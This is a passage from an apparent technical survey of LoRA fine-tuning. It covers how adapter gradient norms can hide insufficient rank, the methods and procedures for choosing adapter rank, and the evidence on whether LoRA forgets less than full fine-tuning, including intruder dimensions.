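This is the supervised loss with the scores multiplied by β, which was 0.2. The DPO results therefore amount to a second supervised comparison. Feng and Yang note how similar the two signals are, and use this to explain why DPO worked almost as well without supervised training first.

More careful DPO experiments on larger models compare adapters only with each other. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 preference pairs, with three seeds per setting. Adapters on the middle third of the layers reached a slightly lower DPO loss than adapters of the same total size spread over all layers. On Llama, however, two AI judges preferred the answers from the model with spread-out adapters. A comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning in DPO would therefore need to measure answer quality as well as loss.

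## Telling from gradient norms when an adapter is too small

When the loss in a LoRA run stops falling, the model may have learned everything it could from the data, or the adapter may be too small to hold the rest. Training software usually logs a gradient norm at every step, but with LoRA a norm close to zero is weak evidence that training has finished. The software computes the norm from the gradients for B and A, which contain only part of the gradient for the full matrix.

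### What the adapter's gradients leave out

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W', the matrix that the layer actually uses. A small change δB in B changes W' by (α/r)·δB·A. To first order, the loss changes by the sum of the entry-by-entry products of G and this change, which equals the same sum for (α/r)GAᵀ and δB. Repeating the step for A gives both gradients:

∇B = (α/r)GAᵀ  ∇A = (α/r)BᵀG

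The gradient for B is zero if every row of G is perpendicular to every row of A. The gradient for A is zero if every column of G is perpendicular to every column of B. Both conditions can hold while G is large.

Suppose the ideal change to a 3 × 3 matrix is M = diag(3, 2, 1), which has those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the loss is ½‖BA − M‖² and we leave out the scaling factor, the gradient with respect to the full matrix is G = BA − M. The best fit at rank 1 is diag(3, 0, 0), for instance with (√3, 0, 0) as both the column B and the row A. At that point G = diag(0, −2, −1), with norm √5 ≈ 2.24. The first row and column of G are zero, and only the first entries of B and A are nonzero, so both adapter gradients are exactly zero. Training stops at a loss of 2.5, whereas a rank-2 adapter could reach 0.5 and a rank-3 adapter could reach 0.

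If the ideal change had been diag(3, 0, 0), the same B and A would have fitted it perfectly, and the logged norm would also have been zero. Zero gradients also don't guarantee the best fit at the given rank. They occur at diag(0, 2, 0) too, where the loss is 5, although after a tiny perturbation training moves towards diag(3, 0, 0).

Xue, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From What Is Used to What Is Missing*, prove the general version. Let U and V be matrices whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the columns of B and the rows of A, respectively. Then G splits into a part that the adapter can follow with a small step and a part that it misses:

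G_follow = UUᵀG + (I − UUᵀ)GVVᵀ
G_miss = (I − UUᵀ)G(I − VVᵀ)

Two full gradients produce the same adapter gradients exactly when they have the same G_follow, even if their G_miss differs. At the end of the rank-1 example, G_follow is zero and G_miss equals G.

Some methods treat a small adapter gradient as a sign of convergence. *GradES* (2025) freezes each LoRA matrix once its combined gradient for A and B falls below a threshold, and ends training when all are frozen. This saves time, but it would stop training whether the adapter had finished learning or run out of capacity. Theory offers little help in telling these cases apart. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, prove that the smallest gradient norm reached in T steps shrinks at a rate of 1/log T. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 100 to 10,000, and the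 bound applies to the adapter's gradient, not the full model's.

G_miss also gives an estimate of what a higher rank would be worth. If its singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, Xue and colleagues show that k added directions can lower the loss by a further

(η/2)(σ₁² + … + σₖ²)

in a local approximation with step size η. In the example with η = 1, the first added direction is worth 2 and the second 0.5, which are exactly the drops from 2.5 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0. The match is exact because the example's loss has the same curvature everywhere. In a language model, the formula holds only near the current weights.

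### What the full gradient costs

Computing G for an N × N matrix takes the N² multiply-adds per token that LoRA normally saves, so the step needs about 50% more compute than an ordinary LoRA step. One 4096 × 4096 gradient takes 34 MB in 16 bits, and the software can discard it after computing the norms of both parts. Averaging G over many batches takes more memory, because the software has to keep running totals, which take about 16 GB for an 8B model.

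Xue and colleagues avoid this with a random probe. They add a term PΩᵀ to the layer, where Ω is a random matrix with a few columns and P starts at zero. The layer's output stays the same, but the backward pass gives P the gradient GΩ. Projecting out the directions of B and A leaves G_missΩ. If the entries of Ω come from a standard normal distribution, the average squared length of the columns of G_missΩ estimates ‖G_miss‖². With 16 columns, the estimate can easily be off by a third, but that is accurate enough to tell a large missing part from a negligible one. The probe needs no more memory than a rank-16 adapter, and developers can sum its results over any number of batches.

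*DT-LoRA* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) computes the same products from the layer's inputs and output gradients, without a probe. The backward pass already has both, so this needs no extra pass through the model.

### How much of the gradient an adapter normally misses

A large part of the gradient normally lies outside the adapter's reach. Zhang and colleagues measured this part in 144 attention matrices while fine-tuning an image-segmentation model. With standard LoRA, it held 85.7 per cent of the gradient's energy (its squared norm). Across ten LoRA variants, the figure ranged from 85.4 to about 97 per cent.

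At any moment, a rank-16 adapter on a 4096 × 4096 matrix can follow 16 × (4096 + 4096 − 16) = 130,816 independent directions out of 16.8 million, or 0.8 per cent. It would miss 99.2 per cent of a gradient with no structure. But these directions change as B and A train. In the 3 × 3 example, a rank-1 adapter that starts in a random direction still ends at diag(3, 0, 0).

The missing share is least useful at the end of training, because once G_follow reaches zero, the share is 100 per cent even if G_miss is only a millionth. A developer therefore needs the sizes of both G_follow and G_miss, and something to compare them with, such as the same measurement at a higher rank.

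Some evidence suggests that the missing part contains useful information. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) applies it directly to the base weights while the adapter trains as usual, and reports a smaller gap to full fine-tuning on language, mathematics and image tasks, although the base is then no longer frozen. *TaRA* (2026) finds that accuracy after training tends to be higher when the adapter's combined gradient is closer in direction to the full gradient during the first 300 steps.

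But an adapter that misses useful directions does not always need a higher rank. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to detect and outline objects in images, full fine-tuning scored 50.7 on average and LoRA scored 38.4 at rank 16. Doubling the rank raised LoRA's score only to 39.2. Their own method, which keeps the total rank at 16 but periodically reassigns some of it to the largest missing directions, scored 46.6. Most of the gap therefore came from which directions the adapter used. They took the settings for ordinary LoRA from earlier papers, so a better learning rate might also have closed part of the gap.

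### Other reasons for a norm to rise or fall

In *Which and When to Admit*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the adapter's gradient norm by an estimate of the full gradient norm, expecting the ratio to fall as the adapter used up its capacity. Instead it rose, and its rank correlation with the training step over 36 runs was +0.39, or +0.71 after smoothing. In the four runs they examined in detail, the adapter's norm grew as its weights moved away from zero, while the estimate of the full norm shrank.

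The formulas for ∇A and ∇B explain the growth. The gradient for A starts at zero because B does, and it rises with B. More generally, the adapter's gradient norm depends on how the product BA is divided between its factors. In the rank-1 example at BA = diag(2, 0, 0), the combined gradient norm is 2 if B and A both have √2 as their first entry. Making B ten times as large and A ten times as small leaves the model unchanged but raises the norm to 14.1. G_follow is unaffected by this division because U and V depend only on the directions of B and A.

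Cao and colleagues also only approximated the denominator, using the gradient at the model's last layer. They had to divide the adapter's norm by the number of adapted layers to make the two comparable. They eventually replaced the ratio with a smoothed training loss, which was about five times less noisy. But a plateau in the loss also can't distinguish an adapter that has run out of capacity from a model that has converged. They argue that their models had not converged, since gradients from the same dataset still pointed in similar directions, but this is indirect evidence at best.

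Batch noise matters most when the true gradient is small. For a batch of b independent examples, the expected squared norm is

‖G‖² + v/b

where v is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the mean. With a true norm of 0.1, v = 64 and a batch of 64, the measured norm is about 1, nearly all of it noise. Averaging over many batches helps. So does taking the dot product of the gradients from two separate batches, since independent noise cancels on average and leaves ‖G‖².

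Clipping can also hide changes in the gradient norm. It scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit, so norms recorded after clipping stay at the limit while the original norms are above it. PyTorch's standard clipping function returns the norm from before clipping, which is the one to log.

In DPO, the loss shrinks the gradient as the model learns to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Each pair's gradient carries the weight β·σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the preferred answer's log-probability gain over the reference model minus the rejected answer's. With β = 0.1, the factor σ(−βΔ) falls from 0.5 at Δ = 0 to 0.0067 at Δ = 50, a 75-fold drop. A falling norm may therefore mean only that the model has separated most pairs. Logging the average of σ(−βΔ) shows how much of the fall comes from this weighting. Similarly, in GRPO, if all answers in a group earn the same reward, every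 advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient apart from any KL penalty.

When training data is mixed, different datasets may compete for the same few directions. In *Routing Is Not Enough*, Chowdhury, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on Python code and biomedical text and found that the two gradients were almost exactly perpendicular. Training on an equal mixture raised perplexity on code (a measure of prediction error) by 683 compared with training on code alone. With a method that adds rank during training, the increase was 1,128. On a second model, the increases were 60 and 67. When mathematics replaced biomedical text, the increase was slightly smaller with the rank-adding method (10.8 against 12.5). The rank-adding method was already worse on code alone because of its schedule, so these results only suggest that more rank may not resolve such a conflict.

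### Giving more rank to layers with larger gradients

If gradients showed where an adapter is too small, developers could use them to distribute rank among layers. Sawant (2026), in *When Gradient Importance Lies*, tested this by training a 1.5B model on school mathematics with GRPO. Sawant first gave every layer rank 32 and measured each layer's adapter gradient, then distributed the same total rank differently in later runs.

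| Allocation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 66.0% |
| Rank 32 in every layer | 74.5% |
| Ranks 20 to 40, by gradient size | 70.0% |
| Ranks 16 to 48, at random | 67.5% |

The 4.5-point drop is nine of 200 test problems in a single run, and the confidence intervals overlap. Training rewards were also nearly the same for all allocations.

Sawant's second finding is better supported. Under random allocation, the correlation between a layer's assigned rank and its share of the gradient was 0.97. One layer's share rose from 3.09 to 4.21 per cent when its rank went from 32 to 48, and another's fell from 3.93 to 2.85 per cent when its rank was cut to 16. Sawant concludes that rank determines apparent importance. Much of the effect probably arises because GAᵀ has one column for each unit of rank, so with α/r fixed, as it was here, its norm should grow roughly as √r. That predicts new shares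 of 3.8 and 2.8 per cent for the two layers. Sawant objects that the effect also appears among matrices of identical size, but their adapters still had different ranks and so different numbers of weights.

The adapter's gradient doesn't measure what the adapter misses, so it is the wrong quantity for judging whether the adapter is too small. GEAR, the method Xue and colleagues built on their theorem, uses G_miss instead. It starts at rank 4, looks for the missing directions with the largest σ² per added weight, and keeps an addition only if the loss on separate training batches falls by more than a set margin. On Llama-3-8B, GEAR averaged 88.5 per cent on eight commonsense tests, compared with 85.0 for LoRA at rank 16. It ended with 14.4 million trained weights, an average rank of about 5.5, compared with LoRA's 41.9 million, so most of the candidate rank was evidently not worth adding. GEAR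 also changes the starting point and the optimizer, so its higher score can't be attributed to the rank allocation alone.

### The gradient's effective dimension

A different approach estimates how many directions the gradient itself needs. *Gradient Intrinsic Dimensionality Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, does this with an entropy. For singular values σᵢ, let pᵢ be σᵢ divided by their sum. The effective rank is then

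exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

which equals r if r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For diag(3, 2, 1) it is 2.75, while the stable rank is 1.56. The paper finds gradients whose effective dimension is more than 100 times LoRA's rank. He and colleagues give values of up to 300, against a typical adapter rank of 8.

RaLoRA, the method proposed in the ICLR paper, arranges each adapter in diagonal blocks to raise its rank towards the gradient's dimension without adding weights. If b small adapters of rank r each cover one of b equal blocks along the diagonal of a d × k matrix, they have r(d + k) weights in total, the same as one ordinary adapter of rank r, but their combined rank can reach br. However, entries outside the blocks stay fixed. The paper reports gains over ordinary LoRA of 5.23 per cent on school mathematics and 5.69 per cent on a programming test. Lee and colleagues found that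 tuning learning rates nearly erases such differences, which is a reason for caution about these gains.

An effective dimension of 300 also does not mean that an adapter needs rank 300. Zhang and colleagues found that a single direction held over 87 per cent of the missing gradient's energy, and four held over 94 per cent. Both results can be true of the same matrix. If one direction holds 87 per cent of the energy and 300 others share the rest equally, the effective rank is about 210, because the entropy uses singular values rather than their squares, which gives the many small ones more weight. Some of the small values in a real gradient may be batch noise. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) argues that neither the gradient's effective rank nor a layer's influence on the loss is a sufficient guide alone, and combines the two using gradients accumulated over several trial steps.

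### Rank that the adapter does not use

The same entropy measure applies to the finished update BA. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) trained a 0.5B model on a mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions, with adapters on one MLP matrix per layer.

| Configured rank | Effective rank | Share used |
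|---|---|---|
| 256 | 145 | 57% |
| 512 | 265 | 52% |
| 896 | 361 | 40% |

Raising an adapter's rank can improve the fit even when the adapter uses only half of the rank it has. The training perplexity fell from 6.10 at rank 4 to 4.61 at rank 128 and 4.38 at rank 512, even as the share of the rank in use declined. At rank 896, the perplexity rose to 4.77.

Sawada and Goyal also added a term to the loss that rewards an even spread of singular values. With a small weight, this term raised the effective rank to at least 92 per cent of the configured rank, but training perplexity changed by no more than 0.07 at ranks 128 to 512. At rank 896, perplexity improved from 4.77 to 4.38, but a method that only limits the size of the update reached 4.40. In a separate test on Hausa alone, a stronger version of the term raised the effective rank from 341 to 838 but worsened training perplexity from 22.6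 to 24.7. A low effective rank is therefore poor evidence that an adapter is too large or too small.

### A procedure for checking adapter size

The most direct test is to change the rank and see whether the loss changes. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) defines the rank a task needs as the smallest rank at which the best adapter's loss is within ε of a target, such as the loss from full fine-tuning. In the 3 × 3 example, that rank is 3 for ε = 0 and 2 for ε = 0.5. A real sweep can only approximate this rank because it measures the loss that training reached rather than the lowest loss the adapter allows.

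A developer can first tune the learning rate at a middle rank, such as 32, trying rates around ten times the usual one for full fine-tuning and extending the range if the best rate lies at its edge. The developer can then train at ranks such as 4, 16, 64 and 256, with the same data order and adapters on all layers. The α/r scaling keeps the best learning rate roughly constant across ranks, but it is worth trying neighbouring rates at the lowest and highest ranks. Repeating one setting with another seed shows how large a difference has to be to matter, and gives a sensible value for ε.

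The third step is a short full fine-tuning run with its own tuned learning rate and the same small batch size. The run has to be long enough for low ranks to fall behind, which often happens only late in training. Training loss is the right measure because this step tests whether the adapter can fit the data, and a model that fits better may still do worse on new examples. In DPO, runs should use the same β or be compared by Δ. In reinforcement learning, average reward replaces loss, and the comparison usually needs several seeds.

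| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All ranks match the full run | The adapter is large enough | Use the smallest rank |
| Low ranks fall behind, high ranks match the full run | The low ranks are too small | Use the smallest rank within ε |
| Loss is still falling at the highest rank and remains above the full run | Even the highest rank may be too small | Raise the rank or use full fine-tuning |
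| All ranks reach the same loss, above the full run | Rank is not the limit | Check batch size, learning rate and adapted layers |
| High ranks do worse than low ones | Training is unstable or badly tuned | Retune the high ranks |

Measuring the full gradient helps when these results are ambiguous or a long full fine-tuning run is too expensive. At the end of a run, the developer holds the adapter fixed and measures G_follow and G_miss over a few hundred batches, using pairs of batches to remove the noise. If G_follow is clearly above zero, the adapter can still improve at its present rank and needs more steps or a better learning rate. If both parts are close to zero, the run has finished. A large gradient in a matrix without an adapter suggests that the matrix needs one, and raising the rank of other adapters will not directly replace it.

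If G_follow is close to zero and G_miss is not, the adapter is probably too small, or stuck in a poor set of directions. To test whether more rank would help, the developer can add the few largest missing directions and continue training, and also train the original adapter for the same number of extra steps as a control. If only the enlarged adapter improves, the extra directions were needed, but if both improve equally, the original run was too short.

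## Forgetting and the shape of the weight change

An adapter with enough capacity to learn the new data can still damage abilities the model already had. Many developers choose LoRA partly because they expect it to cause less of this damage than full fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed, largely because researchers compare the two methods in different ways.

### Comparing at equal learning

Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model before and after fine-tuning, using material unrelated to the new data. Some use multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. Others measure the loss on ordinary text, which can reveal small shifts before any benchmark answer changes. Others count the questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning but gets wrong afterwards.

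A low forgetting score means little on its own, because the model may have learned little. Using fewer steps, a lower learning rate or a smaller adapter usually reduces both learning and forgetting. A useful comparison measures how much each method forgets when both reach the same score on the new task.

Researchers can make this comparison with a Pareto frontier. They plot every checkpoint by its score on the new task and its remaining ability on old ones, and keep only those that no other checkpoint beats on both. Suppose a LoRA run scores 50 on the new task and loses 2 points on old tasks, while a full fine-tuning run scores 60 and loses 6. The LoRA model has forgotten less than the final full fine-tuning model, but an earlier checkpoint from the full fine-tuning run might have scored 52 and lost only 1 point, which would make it better than the LoRA model on both measures.

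### "Learns less and forgets less"

The belief that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning comes in large part from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python files or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning made up to 16 passes over questions with answers, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They ran LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on all layers, and swept the learning rate for each method. They measured old abilities by average accuracy on three benchmarks of common sense and school science.

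| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Old tasks, full | Old tasks, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the 50.9 per cent, which is for rank 64. The new-task columns show each method's best score, which sometimes comes from a different checkpoint than the old-task score next to it.

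LoRA clearly learned less from raw text. With 20 billion tokens of code, it reached about the level that full fine-tuning had reached with 4 billion. Limited capacity is a plausible reason, since a rank-256 adapter on this model has about 640 million weights and would hold about 1.3 billion bits at two bits per weight, while the text could supply up to 20 billion bits. On the much smaller instruction datasets, rank 256 caught up, but on code ranks 16 and 64 did not, scoring 35.8 and 41.7 per cent after four passes.

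LoRA preserved performance on old tasks better than full fine-tuning did, by a large margin after training on code and by less than one point after training on mathematics. When the methods are compared at the same new-task score, the results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. On code, LoRA kept more of its old abilities, although with raw text it needed more tokens to reach that score. On raw mathematical text, the two methods had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting until full fine-tuning improved further on the new task without forgetting more. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. Biderman and colleagues write that these patterns make it hard to conclude whether the methods differ fundamentally.

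They also looked at the change that full fine-tuning had made to each matrix. Alderete and colleagues explain the measure: it is the rank needed to account for 90 per cent of the update's variance, or the smallest k for which

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.9 · (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the update, largest first. This rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter, so 160 to 1,600 if the adapter has rank 16, and it grew during training. Biderman and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the gap in learning. But it describes the solution that full fine-tuning found, which may use far more directions than the task requires. Nothing in ordinary training pushes an unrestricted update towards low rank.

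### What changes when the learning rate varies

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, came to the opposite conclusion about forgetting. They pooled checkpoints from a range of learning rates and drew one learning-forgetting frontier per method, instead of comparing the methods at one learning rate each. They tested GPT-2 on mathematics, code and general instructions, and Llama-2-7B on the mathematics instructions Biderman's team had used. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that learned at least as much and forgot less. Higher LoRA ranks generally came closer to the full fine-tuning frontier.

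The two studies are compatible. When Liu and colleagues kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, LoRA again learned less and forgot less. But full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate, and in their tests this gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA did.

Their evidence is more limited than the general claim suggests. The only test on a 7B model used mathematics instructions, where full fine-tuning had already done better in 2024. LoRA had the advantage on code with a 7B model, but the new evidence on code comes from GPT-2, which is more than 50 times smaller. A developer also has to measure forgetting at many learning rates to find the better checkpoint. Someone who tunes only for the new task may still find that LoRA forgets less.

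Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, help explain why the learning rate matters so much. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights each on a dialogue dataset. Among checkpoints with the same training loss, higher learning rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability and to larger changes in the models' internal activations, as measured by the average angle between the activations' main directions before and after training.

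The reason is that a single step shifts the activations roughly in proportion to its size, while the drop in loss shows diminishing returns. Suppose a step of size s shifts the activations by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/2. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, which is about 1.1 units of shift per unit of loss. A step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, which is 2 units of shift per unit of loss. Many small steps therefore reach the same loss while shifting the activations less.

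Rofin and colleagues also link forgetting to sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Lowering the learning rate late in pretraining makes a model sharper, and sharper models forget more in fine-tuning. Results on GPT-2 or Llama-2 may therefore understate how easily newer models forget, because the newer models were pretrained for much longer.

### Why the studies disagree

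Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused almost exactly the same amount of forgetting. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from four datasets, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and then retested it on the ones it had got right. LoRA used rank 16 and was applied only to the attention layers.

| Dataset | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
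|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| School science (ARC-C) | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |

In total, full fine-tuning forgot 703 of 3,215 questions and LoRA forgot 705. The learned columns also match closely, so this compares forgetting at equal learning. However, both methods used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while developers nearly always use Adam. In the GPT-2 experiments by Liu and colleagues, models trained with SGD forgot far more than those trained with Adam at the same level of learning. With Adam, both totals might be lower, and they might no longer be so close.

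In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), Pandey trained BERT, a small model from 2018, on four language tasks in a row, with five seeds. On average, accuracy on an earlier task fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 points with LoRA.

But the LoRA models had learned much less. Average accuracy at the end was 64.5 per cent with full fine-tuning and 59.5 with LoRA. Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting suggests that accuracy straight after training on each task averaged about 79 per cent with full fine-tuning and 60 with LoRA. All four tasks have two possible answers, so a model can get 50 per cent by guessing, and the LoRA models had little to forget. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for full fine-tuning but probably about ten times too low for LoRA.

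In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found that LoRA can forget either less or more than full fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, separately on six classification tasks. LoRA reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning and forgot less on all six. But when they varied LoRA's learning rate on one task, the runs with high rates forgot more than full fine-tuning did, without any gain in accuracy.

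| Study | Learning rates | Equal learning? | Which method forgot less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Best for the new task | Partly | LoRA on code, full fine-tuning on mathematics |
| Liu and colleagues | A range for each method | Yes | Full fine-tuning |
| Yang and colleagues | Preset, with SGD | Yes | Neither |
| Pandey | The same for both | No | LoRA |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues | A range for LoRA on one task | Yes | LoRA, except at high rates |

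The learning rate explains much of the disagreement. It affects both how much a model learns and how much it forgets at a given level of learning, so if a study uses one rate per method, the difference it finds may mostly reflect the choice of rates. Shuttleworth's six-task result is also inconclusive, because full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting. Only the frontier study varied the rate for both methods and compared them at equal learning, but its LoRA results come from two old models.

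The task probably matters too. Biderman's team suggest that mathematics in English is closer to the pretraining data than code is, so learning it may overwrite less. In *Least but not Last* (2026), a study of image tasks, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning in most comparisons, often at nearly the same accuracy. In one, both reached 92.9 per cent on the new task, but LoRA lost 6.6 points elsewhere and full fine-tuning lost 5.3. But for refusal training, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that LoRA preserved far more reasoning ability than full fine-tuning at comparable safety.

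Ordinary LoRA is a fairly safe choice among adapter methods for limiting forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six of these methods on 7B and 8B language models and an image generator, with tuned learning rates and usually three seeds. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently while staying competitive on the new tasks. PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the largest singular components of the pretrained matrix, often forgot more. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning.

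### Which weight changes do damage

The theory in Liu and colleagues shows why rank alone says little about forgetting. Pretraining ends near a minimum of its loss, where small changes to the weights have almost no first-order effect. The second-order effect remains. After some simplification, the extra loss from changing one matrix by ΔW is proportional to

½ · E‖ΔW·x‖²

where x is the input that the layer receives on pretraining text and E is the average over that text. Splitting ΔW into its singular values σᵢ and input directions vᵢ gives

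½ · Σ σᵢ² · E[(vᵢ·x)²]

The damage from each direction of a weight change is proportional to its squared singular value times the average squared strength of old inputs along that direction. Suppose a rank-one change has a singular value of 2, a rank-four change has four singular values of 1, and old inputs have an average squared strength of 1 along every direction involved. Both changes then do the same damage, 2. If the rank-one change instead points along a direction where old inputs have an average squared strength of only 0.1, its damage is 0.2.

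The same formula may explain why Adam suits a model that was pretrained with Adam. Adam's steps are about the same size for every weight, so no entry of the update gets much larger than the others. If no entry exceeds m in absolute value, then no output of the layer can change by more than m times the sum of the absolute values in x. For an input of length 1, that sum is 1 if only one entry is nonzero, and 2 if four entries are 0.5 and the rest are zero. The limit is therefore lower for sparse inputs, in which most entries are near zero. Liu and colleagues found that pretraining with Adam produces much sparser inputs than pretraining with Muon, a newer optimizer. In their GPT-2 experiments, models pretrained with Muon had the best trade-off when they were also fine-tuned with Muon.

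With LoRA, Adam limits the steps in B and A instead. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, so entries can become large where a few rows of B and columns of A are large. Liu and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, LoRA generally cannot produce the best update. Those assumptions are strong. One is that the loss on the new task changes linearly with the weights, which is reasonable only for small weight changes.

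### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that weight matrices fine-tuned with LoRA contain directions that barely resemble any in the original matrices. They call these directions intruder dimensions. A singular vector of a fine-tuned matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold ε. The researchers looked mainly at the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix, and tried many thresholds.

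A vector can be unlike every old singular vector, even though together they span the whole space, because it can be a mixture of very many of them. If it contains equal parts of 4,096 perpendicular directions, its cosine similarity with each is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose the largest singular value of the original matrix is 10, and the adapter adds a change of size 12 along such a mixed direction. In the new matrix, an unfamiliar direction then ranks first by singular value, and all the old ones move down a place.

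LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, because it made small adjustments to the existing directions. A LoRA run at rank 2048 had no intruders and looked like full fine-tuning. Low stable rank may contribute to intruders. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than their configured rank. With a lower stable rank, an update of the same total size has larger individual singular values, so one of them is more likely to exceed those of the original matrix.

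High learning rates also led to more intruders in the RoBERTa runs, where the number of intruders had a correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text. Across the Llama-2-7B checkpoints, the correlation was 0.59. Keeping α at 8 for all ranks, instead of setting it to twice the rank, gave more intruders and more forgetting at similar accuracy on the new task. Thinking Machines also keeps α fixed, at 32, but tunes the learning rate to go with it, and nobody seems to have counted intruders in its models.

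Correlation alone would leave open whether the intruders do the damage, so Shuttleworth and colleagues edited them directly. In each matrix they took the largest intruder, with singular value σ and vectors u and v, and changed the weights to

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)·σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1 per cent. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 also reduced forgetting by a third, with no loss of accuracy. Enlarging the intruders increased forgetting. Forgetting also increased when, as a control, the researchers shrank original directions with similar singular values instead of the intruders.

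This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models. They cannot be the main cause of forgetting in general, because fully fine-tuned models forget without having them. Two thirds of the forgetting also remained after the edit in both examples, although smaller intruders that the edit did not change may have caused part of it.

In a related edit, Li and colleagues restored selected parts of the original matrices after training, grouping the parts by the size of their singular values. On average, restoring the largest components reduced forgetting the most for all six adapter methods. In some cases this changed the weights less than the alternatives did, so the size of the edit cannot explain the whole effect. The changes useful for the new task were in the largest components for PiSSA, but for the other methods their location varied with the model and the task.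 In principle, then, a developer could often undo part of the forgetting without giving up what the model has learned.

### Several trainings in a row

Intruder dimensions accumulate when a model goes through several rounds of LoRA training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the LoRA adapter into the weights after each task and starting a fresh one. Each round added new intruders, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Models trained at the lowest ranks had the most intruders and lost the most performance on earlier tasks.

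Pandey's sequence of four tasks seems to show the opposite, but the experiments differed. In Shuttleworth's, both methods learned the first task equally well, and the team retrained the small output layer for each task before testing it. Their scores therefore reflect damage to the model's internal features and not just a mismatched output layer.

A sensible precaution, which Shuttleworth and colleagues also recommend, is to keep adapters separate instead of merging them one after another. This works when each request needs only one adapter, but not when every answer depends on all the training so far, as with successive rounds of preference training. The evidence comes from a small classification model, and merging the adapters of a large language model may do less damage if each update is small compared with the original weights.

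### How far and where the weights move

Reinforcement learning changes weights very little with either method. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared two models before and after training. Full fine-tuning changed the attention and MLP matrices by about a thousandth of their norm, and LoRA changed them about a seventh as much. In both models, almost no weight moved by more than 1 per cent of its matrix's standard deviation.

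The sevenfold difference cannot be attributed to the method alone, because the LoRA model had 32 billion weights and trained for 100 steps, while the fully fine-tuned one had 14 billion and trained for 200. If movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, training both models for the same number of steps would reduce the ratio to about 3.5.

The location of the changes is more certain. The LoRA run had no adapter on the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or on the output layer, which turns vectors into token scores, so neither layer changed. Full fine-tuning changed both, but less than half as much as it changed the attention and MLP matrices.

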